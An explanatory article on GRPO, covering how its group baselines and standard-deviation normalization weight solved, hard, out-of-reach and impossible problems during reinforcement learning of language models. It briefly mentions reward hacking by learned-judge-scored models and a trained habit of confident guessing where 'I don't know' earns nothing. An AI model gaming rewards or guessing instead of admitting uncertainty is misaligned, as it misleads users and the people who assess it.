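# What group-relative reward normalization teaches models about hard, impossible and already-solved problems

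## How a model learns from groups of its own answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a method for training language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several answers to one problem, and a program scores each of them. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 to make a model better at mathematics. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, describes it as the "de facto" choice for training models to reason.

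The original form of the method also divides the scores by their standard deviation within the group. This changes how much weight each problem carries in training, most of all for problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

### Training with a checker

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and these probabilities determine how likely it is to write any given answer. Ordinary training raises the probability of existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answer and receives a score, called the reward, which determines whether that answer becomes more or less likely.

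The scorer may be a learned judge, which is a second model that has learned what people prefer, or a checker, which is an ordinary program. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, contrasts learned judges with programs such as unit tests and exact-match checks. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model, the checker for mathematics returns 1 if the model's final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task.

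A checker for mathematics scores only the final answer, so a sound argument with a slip in the last line gets 0 and a muddled one that reaches the right number gets 1.

### From a score to an update

Training has to turn the reward into a change in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its probabilities. The usual tool is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces it to one line, which in slightly different symbols reads:

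$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is an answer the model wrote, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to that answer. The gradient term gives the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ sets how far to move and which way. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero causes no change.

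The simplest choice for $A$ is the reward itself. This gives the right update on average, but a very noisy one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats that noise as the central difficulty of policy gradients. Suppose a checker gave 10 for a wrong answer and 11 for a right one. Training would raise the probability of every sampled answer, and the difference of 1 between right and wrong would be small compared with the size of the update. Subtracting 10.5 from each reward leaves −0.5 for a wrong answer and +0.5 for a right one, so the update lowers the probability of wrong answers and raises that of right ones.

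The number to subtract is the baseline. It leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1 and cannot all rise together. In symbols, the average gradient term over the model's own answers is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0,$$

and multiplying zero by a baseline still gives zero. The argument needs one condition, that the baseline does not depend on which answer the model happened to draw.

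A natural baseline is the model's average reward on the problem. With scores of 1 and 0, this is the pass rate $p$, the probability that the current model's answer is graded correct. A correct answer then has an advantage of +0.1 when $p = 0.9$ and +0.9 when $p = 0.1$. Since $p$ is unknown, the training program has to estimate it.

### Estimating the baseline, from PPO to GRPO

Before GRPO, the common approach was to train a second network to predict reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually uses such a network, called a value function. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. For a language model, the value function predicts, at each token, the reward still to come given the text so far. The advantage compares what happened with that prediction, so different tokens in one answer can have different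 advantages.

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek removed the value network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the network has to be accurate at every token. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long chains of reasoning often revise or contradict their earlier steps, so a partial answer is a poor predictor of the final score.

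GRPO measures the baseline instead of learning it. For each problem the model writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Mean-centring subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Standardizing does the same, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a false start or to the step that solved the problem.

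In the 2024 experiments, the model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a learned judge assigned the rewards. Training on about 144,000 questions raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, used the same formula with rule-based checkers and 16 answers per question. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and that result led many people outside DeepSeek to use GRPO.

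These gains do not show that a group average is a better baseline than a learned one. When DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse with one parameter at a common default, but came close to GRPO once that parameter was carefully tuned. GRPO's advantage is mostly that it needs less compute and less tuning.

The two baselines behave differently when every answer fails. If a value network predicted a reward of 0.1, each failure has an advantage of roughly −0.1, and training still pushes the model away from those answers. In GRPO, every reward equals the group's average of 0, so every advantage is 0.

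Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that including the answer being judged in the group's average does no harm, though it may seem to break the condition on baselines. Subtracting the group's average gives $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the average of the other answers, which is a proper baseline. For eight answers this constant factor is 7/8, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it.

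In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) describe the advantage as proportional to an unbiased estimate when it is only mean-centred, but as biased when it is also divided by the standard deviation. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the division for this reason.

GRPO also keeps a safeguard from PPO called clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. The original version of GRPO adds a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from the starting model. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent coding model, large open training systems have converged on leaving this penalty out.

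### A group of eight, worked through

When correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the advantages depend only on how many answers in the group are correct. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Standardizing gives each correct answer an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) credits Mroueh with the same result, written in terms of the pass rate $p$ as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The table applies both versions to a group of eight, a common size.

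| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Standardized: each correct answer | Standardized: each wrong answer | Mean-centred only: each correct answer | Mean-centred only: each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
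| 8 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 | none in group |

In every row, the advantages sum to zero. When one answer succeeds and seven fail, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The signs reverse when one answer fails and seven succeed. An answer's advantage is large in magnitude when its outcome is rare in the group, whether it succeeds or fails.

Dividing by the standard deviation scales all the advantages in a group by the same factor, so it changes how much the group counts relative to other groups but not which answers go up or down. In groups of eight, a lone success has 1.75 times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group after mean-centring alone, and 2.65 times after standardizing. The largest possible advantage also rises with group size, since a lone success among $G$ answers gets $\sqrt{G-1}$, or +7.94 with DeepSeek's original 64 answers.

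The rows for 0 and 8 are unanimous groups, for which the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The table uses the standard deviation that divides by $G$, so software that divides by $G-1$ gives standardized values about 6% smaller than those shown.

### Solved, hard, out-of-reach and impossible problems

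The pass rate also divides training problems into three kinds. A solved problem is one that the current model answers correctly almost every time. A hard problem has a low pass rate, but one high enough for successes to appear regularly. At a pass rate of 5%, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one success. An out-of-reach problem has a correct answer, but the current model almost never finds it. At a pass rate of one in 10,000, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight contains a success.

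A problem is impossible if no legitimate answer to it can be marked correct. The question may have no answer, or the answer key or checker may be wrong.

Solved, hard and out-of-reach are loose categories, and problems move between them as the model improves. But an impossible problem stays impossible however good the model becomes, unless someone fixes the question or the checker.

During training, though, out-of-reach and impossible problems look the same. The advantage formula uses only the scores, so eight zeros produce the same result whether the problem is just beyond the model's ability or contains a misprint. As Bay and Yearick put it, GRPO "does not decide truth by itself". A success is ambiguous too. Suppose the key lists 12 where the true answer is 21, and one answer in eight reaches 12 through a mistake. That answer receives +2.65, the same as a genuine first solution to a hard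 problem.

Telling the cases apart takes information from outside the group, and developers do some of this work before they normalize the scores. DeepSeek used a language model to generate test cases for programming problems, then threw out the tests that known correct programs failed. Mellum 2's developers give 0 to an answer that the checker cannot score, but if the checker is temporarily unavailable, the system tries again. Otherwise, training would treat an outage as a failure by the model. Neither precaution helps when the reference answer is wrong.

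### Three possible causes of a habit

If a model comes out of this kind of training with a habit of guessing at problems it cannot solve, the reward could be responsible. When the checker gives 0 both to a wrong answer and to "I don't know", only a guess has a chance of earning a point, however the rewards are normalized afterwards. The normalization (mean-centring, with or without dividing by the standard deviation) could strengthen or weaken the habit by changing how much each group counts. The choice of problems could too, because it determines how often the model meets questions where a guess can earn a point.

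Published training recipes often change more than one of these at once, which makes the effects hard to separate. Mellum 2's developers dropped the division by the standard deviation and also discarded unanimous groups, an approximate form of dynamic sampling. Either change could explain any difference in behavior between their model and one trained with the 2024 formula.

The GRPO set-up in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) keeps the original advantage formula but adds further reward terms to the pass-or-fail test result. Eight attempts that all pass the tests can therefore receive different advantages because they differ in length or in how they ended. With a plain 1-or-0 reward, all eight would have an advantage of zero, so the signal from solved problems here comes from the added reward terms rather than the normalization.

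## Groups in which every answer gets the same score

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing about the problem from that group. Mean-centring is enough to cause this, because if every reward is $c$, the group's average is also $c$, and $c - c = 0$.

Dividing by the standard deviation cannot restore the signal, because there is no difference between the scores to enlarge. Dr. GRPO, which skips this division, loses the signal in the same way.

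The division therefore does not cause the missing signal. In all-correct groups, mean-centring does. Without a baseline, eight correct answers would each have an advantage of 1, and training would reinforce all of them. Eight wrong answers would have an advantage of 0 even without a baseline, because the checker gave them 0. If it gave them −1 instead, training without a baseline would make all eight less likely, and mean-centring would cancel that effect.

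### How often groups are unanimous

The model writes the answers in a group independently, so each is correct with probability $p$ whatever the others contain. All $G$ answers are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. Both cannot happen at once, so the two probabilities add:

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

For a group of eight answers and a pass rate of 0.05, the chance of eight failures is $0.95^8$, or 66.3%, and the chance of eight successes is negligible. The table gives the sum of these two chances for several pass rates and group sizes.

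| Pass rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With eight answers per group, most groups are unanimous once the pass rate falls below about 8% or rises above about 92%. Pass rates of 5% and 95% produce the same share of unanimous groups, but nearly all of those groups are failures at 5% and successes at 95%.

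At any pass rate strictly between 0 and 1, a larger group is less likely to have every answer get the same score, but near 0 or 1 the chance falls very slowly as the group grows. At a pass rate of one in 10,000, the model has to write about 6,900 answers for an even chance of at least one success. At exactly 0 or 1, increasing the group size doesn't help. An impossible problem has a pass rate of 0 unless the model sometimes makes a mistake that matches an incorrect answer key.

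The formula applies to one problem at a time. Using a model's average pass rate instead underestimates the share of unanimous groups when pass rates vary between problems. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses an average of 2% for a model that had deteriorated in training, and calculates that 85% of groups of eight would be unanimous. But if the model always solved 2% of the problems and never solved the rest, the average would be the same and every group would be unanimous.

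Bay and Yearick applied the formula to each problem in Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems. The dataset records how often Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, solved each problem in 64 attempts. At these pass rates, 59% of groups of four answers would be unanimous, falling to 44% for groups of eight, 32% for 16, 23% for 32 and 17% for 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, close to the calculated 44%.

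They also found that 11.2% of the problems would produce groups with identical scores at every group size, because Llama had failed 4.0% of the problems in all 64 attempts and solved 7.2% in all 64. This estimate treats 0 out of 64 as a pass rate of exactly zero. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing 64 failures in a row, so some of the 11.2% would eventually produce a group with mixed scores. The pass rates also come from one fixed model, whereas they would change from step to step during training.

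The share of unanimous groups logged in real training runs is at least as high. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on MATH with groups of eight in which 58.8% of 16,882 training steps produced unanimous groups. When Liu, Qian and colleagues trained two models to use software tools in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), only about 20% of the prompts gave any signal.

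The problem also persists as the model improves. In the MATH run, the share of unanimous groups rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Bay and Yearick saw a similar rise in a simulation of 6,000 problems, caused by problems the simulated model had mastered. In the tool-use runs, when the model solved a prompt in every attempt during one pass through the data, it did so again in the next pass more than 80% of the time for single-turn tasks and 90% for multi-turn ones.

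### Problems that stay unsolved

A problem that the model always fails could start to give a training signal once the model improves. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Out of 2,000 competition problems, the model failed 147 in all 64 attempts. They then trained it on all 2,000 problems for 1,200 steps, using GRPO with groups of eight, and retested the 147 at regular checkpoints with eight attempts each.

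The share of the 147 problems with at least one success rose to about 24% in the first 300 to 400 steps, then levelled off. At the end of training, more than three quarters still had no success in eight attempts. A few of these could have had a success between tests, so this does not prove that none of them gave any signal.

Most of the 147 problems are probably out of reach rather than impossible. Zhu and Han kept only problems for which a DeepSeek-R1 solution matched the answer key, and a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, matched it on 136 of the 147.

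Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, counted successes over whole training runs on problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. The share of these problems that the model never answered correctly during training was 23.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 37.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 47.2% for Qwen2.5-3B. These figures are on the high side because they include any problem with no success in at least one of three runs. They also can't be used to rank the models, because each model trained on different problems.

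In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked at whether test results are worse when more groups contain only failed answers. They compared two versions of GRPO at a series of checkpoints and divided each version's test score by the better of the two scores. This relative score tended to be lower when the share of problems on which every answer failed was higher, with a correlation of −0.86. That share was above 35% in their training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

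The correlation between the number of all-failed groups and test scores would be negative even if those groups did no harm, because a weaker model fails more problems in both training and testing. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate runs. To show that all-failed groups lower test scores, an experiment would have to change the number of those groups and nothing else.

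### The KL penalty

Some training systems discard groups whose answers all get the same score, and others get a training signal from them. Plain GRPO leaves them in the batch, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this shrinks the average update. The rewards on such a problem then don't change the model's answers to it, though the answers can still change for other reasons.

One reason is the KL penalty, in versions of GRPO that keep it. Its pull toward the starting model does not depend on the rewards, so in a unanimous group it is all that remains of the update:

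$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; -\beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the current model has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the first step the two models are identical, so the penalty has no effect. Once training on other problems has changed the model, the penalty pulls it back toward the starting model. On a problem that the starting model always failed, this tends to restore the original failed answers.

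*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that nearly isolates this effect, using 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. When the model trained on these problems alone, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The penalty limited how far the model drifted but did not make it more capable. If developers leave the penalty out, as many now do, a group whose answers all get the same score contributes nothing to the update.

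### Spillover from other problems

The other reason is that a language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that makes one solution more likely also changes the probabilities of answers to other problems. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, each problem had its own parameter, which didn't change when that problem gave no signal.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for this spillover. Suppose the model trains on answer $y$ to problem $x$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the probability of an answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by approximately

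$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x').$$

The dot product at the end compares the two answers' gradients. It is positive if making one answer more likely also makes the other more likely, and negative if it makes the other less likely. The reward on $x'$ does not appear in the formula, so the formula still applies when $x'$ is an impossible problem and $y'$ is a guess or "I don't know". For example, if training on solvable problems reinforces confident final answers, the model may start to give more of them on impossible problems too, even though no group of answers to those problems produced a training signal.

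Zhu and Han found that training a model on some problems made it much better at others it had failed in every attempt. Of 200 problems set aside for testing, Qwen3-1.7B had failed 22 in all 64 attempts. In a new test with eight attempts at each of these 22, it got one of 176 answers right (0.6%). After GRPO training on the 2,000 other problems, it got 42 of 176 right (23.9%). A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, went from 0% to 16.5%. Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the 8,192-token limit rather than from better mathematics.

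Those 42 correct answers must cover at least six of the 22 problems, or 27%. That is close to the 24% for the 147 never-solved problems that were in the training set. The comparison is rough with only 22 problems, but it suggests that the model also improved on the 147 mainly because of training on other problems.

Spillover can also do harm. Nguyen and colleagues collected correct answers that a model had written before training, then tracked the probability it gave them as it trained on other problems. The probability fell on average, and the effect of each update became more negative as training went on. The share of test problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts also dropped below its starting level after about 300 steps, even though its accuracy on single attempts was rising. This suggests that the model had not merely switched to different correct solutions. In Zhu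 and Han's run, however, the same measure rose slightly on 90 AIME problems, from 57.8% to 60.0%.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding easier problems helps a model with problems it almost never solves. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, either alone or together with 256 problems it already solved about 30% of the time. The easier problems sped up progress on the hard ones at first, but the share of hard problems solved then levelled off below the level reached by training on the hard ones alone. Adding problems the model solved about 60% of the time gave an even worse result.

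A smaller experiment used one hard problem and one easy one. Adding an unrelated easy problem stalled progress on the hard one. A closely related easy problem slowed it less, but the model still learned more slowly than with the hard problem alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of training to keep improving the model where it already earns rewards instead of finding rewards elsewhere. Their runs had no KL penalty by default, so the penalty is unlikely to explain the slower learning.

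These findings are compatible with those of Zhu and Han, who compared a trained model with an untrained one, while Qu and colleagues compared mixed training with training on the hard problems alone. Training on easier problems can be better than no training and still worse than training on the hard problems, provided the model occasionally solves a hard one. The problems in *POPE* were probably also harder for the model, since Qu and colleagues selected them using up to 128 attempts and a limit of 32,000 tokens.

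A problem seems to benefit more from spillover when its gradients resemble those of other problems. Chen and colleagues studied hard problems that the model sometimes answered correctly but never improved on. The gradients from those correct answers had little in common with the gradients from the rest of the training set. The researchers also added simpler subproblems whose solutions would lead to the original answers. The model learned these well but made little progress on the originals, so two problems can look alike to a person and still require different changes to the parameters.

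Training on other problems can also make the model worse at problems it has already solved. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes training on one problem at a time, in which relearning one ability suppressed others learned earlier, sometimes only temporarily. A group in which every answer is correct does nothing to prevent such a loss, apart from any KL penalty. Training on that problem resumes only when the model starts to fail it again and the group contains both correct and incorrect answers.

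## What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Unanimous groups give no training signal with or without the division by the standard deviation. In mixed groups, the division changes how much each problem counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO partly because the division gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. Other researchers complain that GRPO neglects hard problems. Both descriptions are correct, but they refer to different quantities.

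### One update, with and without the division

Let $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ be the change in parameters that makes answer $i$ more likely. The update from a group is the average of these directions, each multiplied by the answer's advantage. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, and write $\bar s_+$ for the average direction of the correct answers and $\bar s_-$ for that of the wrong ones. With the standardized advantages for rewards of 1 and 0, the update is

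$$g = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar s_+ - (G-k)\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\;\bar s_-\right] = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

The factor in front is the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$. Bay and Yearick call this result the group-standard-deviation identity.

It may seem odd that dividing by $\sigma$ produces an update proportional to $\sigma$. But mean-centring alone gives advantages of $(G-k)/G$ and $-k/G$, and the same sum then comes to

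$$g = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) = \sigma^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

The division cancels one of the two factors of $\sigma$ and leaves the direction of the update unchanged.

The identity holds for rewards of 1 or 0 on the first update after sampling, when clipping has no effect. It leaves out the KL penalty. The factors for groups of eight are below, each also given as a share of the factor for an evenly split group.

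| Correct answers out of 8 | With the division ($\sigma$) | Without it ($\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 (66%) | 0.109 (44%) |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 (87%) | 0.188 (75%) |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 (97%) | 0.234 (94%) |
| 4 | 0.500 (100%) | 0.250 (100%) |

Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap between a group with one success and seven failures and an evenly split group, but the evenly split group still counts for more. The lone success gets a very large advantage, +2.65, but it is only one answer, and the seven failures have small advantages.

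The length of the update depends on both the factor and the length of the contrast $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$, which can vary between problems.

### The objective behind each version

Averaging over many groups shows what each version of the method maximizes. The pass rate $p$ is the total probability of all correct answers, so its gradient is $p$ times the average direction of a correct answer. That average direction is therefore $\nabla p / p$. The directions of all answers average to zero, for the same reason that a baseline does no harm, so the average direction of a wrong answer is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. The average contrast is then

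$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

In a large group, $\sigma^2$ is close to $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the contrast by $\sigma^2$ or by $\sigma$ gives

$$\text{mean-centred: } \nabla p, \qquad \text{standardized: } \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right).$$

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) showed that dividing by the standard deviation makes training raise the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over problems, instead of the average pass rate $p$. Statisticians have long used this transformation because it gives a measured success rate roughly the same variance whatever the true rate is.

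Both objectives are highest when the model solves every problem every time, but they weight progress toward that point differently. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a small gain in the pass rate $p$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 4.6 at 0.05 or 0.95. Without the division, the weight is always 1.

This matters when an update helps one problem and hurts another. Suppose an update raises the pass rate on a hard problem from 5% to 10% and lowers it on a medium one from 50% to 42%. The average pass rate falls by 1.5 points. But on the arcsine scale the gain is 0.192 and the loss is 0.161, so the update raises the standardized objective.

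Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias in the sense that the updates do not follow the gradient of average accuracy, even with unlimited samples. Whether that is a fault depends on whether average accuracy on the training problems is the right goal.

### Do hard problems get too much weight or too little?

Liu and colleagues compare the standardized update with the mean-centred one and find that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups whose rewards vary little. These groups come from problems the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

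In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead sum the absolute values of the standardized advantages in a group. The total is $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is now the share of correct answers in that group. This total is largest at $p = 0.5$, and they conclude that GRPO favours medium problems and undertrains hard ones.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about GRPO and its variants in *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR*. But their formula for the total, $2Gp(1-p)$, is the one for Dr. GRPO, and their main experiments also use Dr. GRPO's advantages, which aren't divided by the standard deviation. The division therefore cannot cause the neglect of hard problems they describe, and it actually reduces that neglect.

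The table compares the quantities for large groups. "Total push" is the sum of absolute advantages divided by the same sum at a pass rate of 0.5. Pass rates of 0.75, 0.95 and 0.99 give the same numbers as 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01.

| Pass rate | Weight per unit of improvement, standardized | Total push, standardized | Total push, mean-centred | Push relative to Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 20% | 4% | 5.0 times |
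| 0.05 | 4.6 | 44% | 19% | 2.3 times |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 87% | 75% | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives each unit of improvement more weight as the pass rate nears 0 or 1, but the total push falls because the pass rate is harder to move there. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, one parameter controls each problem, and a small change in that parameter moves the pass rate by $p(1-p)$ times as much. This factor is 0.0475 at a pass rate of 5% and 0.25 at 50%. Multiplying by the weights of 4.6 and 2 gives pushes of 0.22 and 0.5, so the harder problem gets less than half the push despite its larger weight.

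Mean-centring therefore leaves hard problems with little influence, and dividing by the standard deviation restores part of it. Dividing by the standard deviation again would make the total push equal for every mixed group. Yang, Guo and colleagues get the same effect for problems with pass rates below 50% by sampling more answers to them. They show that, in the idealized case, this maximizes the log-odds of success, $\log(p/(1-p))$.

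Standardizing makes the squared advantages average exactly 1 in every mixed group, so no kind of problem gets larger advantages overall. On very easy and very hard problems, only the rare answers, such as a lone success or a lone failure, get larger advantages than answers to evenly split problems. A common summary of the Dr. GRPO argument misses this distinction. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, describes very easy and very hard problems as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones.

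This arithmetic doesn't determine how much weight hard problems should get. When Yang, Guo and colleagues sampled more answers to hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 83.5% of test problems at least once in 128 attempts. Sampling 32 answers to every problem used more compute and gave 80.3%. Single-attempt accuracy was almost the same, at 57.3% and 57.0%. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because they chose its checkpoint by the 128-attempt score and the other checkpoint by single-attempt accuracy. Yu and colleagues rescaled the advantages toward harder or easier problems and found that learning was most efficient when easier problems counted more at first and harder ones later.

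### A smaller effect in groups of eight

The arcsine objective describes very large groups. In a mixed group of eight, the standard deviation is at least 0.331, so the division multiplies an update by at most 3.02, never by 4.6 or 10. For an even split, it multiplies the update by 2. In groups of two, the only mixed result is one success and one failure, so the division doubles every update.

Bay and Yearick calculate that, for a problem with a pass rate of 5%, the average factor in groups of eight is only 54% of its large-group value, mostly because in so many groups all the answers get the same reward. At a pass rate of 50%, it is 93%. Mean-centring alone gives the 5% problem 19% of the push of the 50% problem. Dividing by the standard deviation raises that share to 25% in groups of eight, rather than the 44% in the table. For the average factor to come within 5% of its large-group value,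 groups need 69 answers at a pass rate of 5% and 11 at a pass rate of 50%.

The same gap appears in their estimates for the Big-Math problems. In the large-group limit, the division raises the share of the total push that goes to extreme problems, those with pass rates below 10% or above 90%, from 13.9% to 24.7%. The share for problems with pass rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. In their simulation with groups of eight, the share for extreme problems rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Some of that increase goes to problems the model has nearly mastered, because the division treats very high and very low pass rates alike.

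Small differences in each update can still add up. In the simulation, which started from the Big-Math pass rates, the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start reached an average pass rate of 0.99 after 150 steps when dividing by the standard deviation, and 0.88 without it.

However, the simulated policy is highly simplified. Learning on one problem doesn't affect the others, and there is no reasoning to learn. Dividing by $\sigma$ also at least doubles every update, since $\sigma$ is never above 0.5. If both versions used the same learning rate, part of the gap between them comes from larger steps on all problems rather than from the extra weight on hard ones.

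### A bias that appears only in mixed groups

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a different bias that also affects mean-centred advantages. They compare an answer's estimated advantage (its reward minus the group's average) with its true advantage (its reward minus the pass rate). In mixed groups, the estimate is on average too low for problems with pass rates below 50% and too high for those with pass rates above 50%.

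When a problem has a pass rate of 5%, 66.3% of groups of eight contain only failures. Almost all of the remaining 33.7% are mixed, with both successes and failures. Each mixed group has at least one success, so its average reward is at least 0.125. Over the mixed groups, the average reward is 0.149 instead of 0.05, so the estimated advantages are too low by about 0.099.

The all-failed groups have the opposite error. Each wrong answer has a true advantage of −0.05 but an estimated advantage of 0, which is 0.05 too high. When weighted by how often they occur, the two errors are each about 0.033 in size and cancel, so the estimate is unbiased over all groups. Yang, Chen and colleagues state this and limit their result to mixed groups.

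Mixed groups exaggerate the advantage of wrong answers but not of correct ones. A correct answer to this problem has a true advantage of 0.95, and its estimate in mixed groups averages 0.83, or 7/8 of the true value. This constant factor is harmless and comes from including an answer in its own group's average. A wrong answer has a true advantage of −0.05, but its estimate averages −0.145 in mixed groups, almost three times the true value, and is 0 in all-failed groups. The average over all groups is −0.044, again 7/8 of the true value.

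Unanimous groups add zero to the update, so leaving them out of the sum does not bias it. Training would be biased if a system kept sampling the same problem until it got a mixed group. The 5% problem would then count about three times as much as in ordinary mean-centred training.

Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias within mixed groups. If the formula used the true pass rate, a correct answer to this problem would have a standardized advantage of 4.36, but in a group of eight its advantage is at most 2.65.

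Yang, Chen and colleagues correct for the bias by using the model's results in earlier batches to give hard problems more weight. They report better scores on five mathematics benchmarks. The mean-centred estimate was already unbiased over all groups, so this gain suggests that extra weight on hard problems can be useful, not that mean-centring had the average gradient wrong.

### The case for the division

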